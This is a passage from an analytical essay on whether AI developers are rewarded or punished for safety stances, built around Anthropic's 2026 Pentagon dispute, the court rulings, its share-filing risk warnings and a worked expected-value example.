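Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that a safety stance can also create political danger. The company would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government refused to accept these restrictions. In February, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that marks a supplier as a danger to national security.

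By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation under a different law, 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

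In its share filing, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned that its positions on regulation and safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Anthropic said it could face investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It also said its dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation however the courts rule, and might lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

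Companies list every danger they can think of in a share filing, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so a warning there is weak evidence that the danger is likely. The risk section is about 30% of Anthropic's filing, according to Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. But Anthropic's warning about backlash describes something that had already happened to the company. Such a warning also isn't standard in the industry, since SpaceX's prospectus earlier in the year did not seem to mention opposition to AI itself, according to Gizmodo. SpaceX warned only of a backlash against its chatbot Grok's behavior.

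Being open about risk can also hurt a developer in court. Chakravorti reports that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". A company that studies a danger and publishes the results gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew about the danger. This could discourage developers from looking for problems, or at least from writing about them.

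Such punishment can reverse the result of the first example in this section. There, the conditional threat meant that spending 2 on safety saved the firm 3.5, a net gain of 1.5. If the firm's safety stance also adds more than 3 percentage points to the chance that politicians will take half its value, the firm loses more than 1.5 in expected value, and the spending is no longer worthwhile.

It is less clear whether this applies to ordinary safety work. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting how a customer could use its models, not for testing them or securing its computers. OpenAI's costly new monitoring caused it no comparable trouble. A developer could therefore spend heavily on testing and still avoid most of the risk by keeping quiet about politics. The financial damage from the dispute looks modest so far, since investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion two months after the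 appeals ruling. They might have valued it more highly without the dispute, and a later administration could treat the company better or worse.

If a developer spends on safety quietly, however, voters and politicians won't know to reward it, and after an accident they would be more likely to punish the whole industry. Anthropic told investors that it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy and backing political groups. If politicians treat Anthropic worse than less cautious rivals, other developers will have less reason to follow its example.
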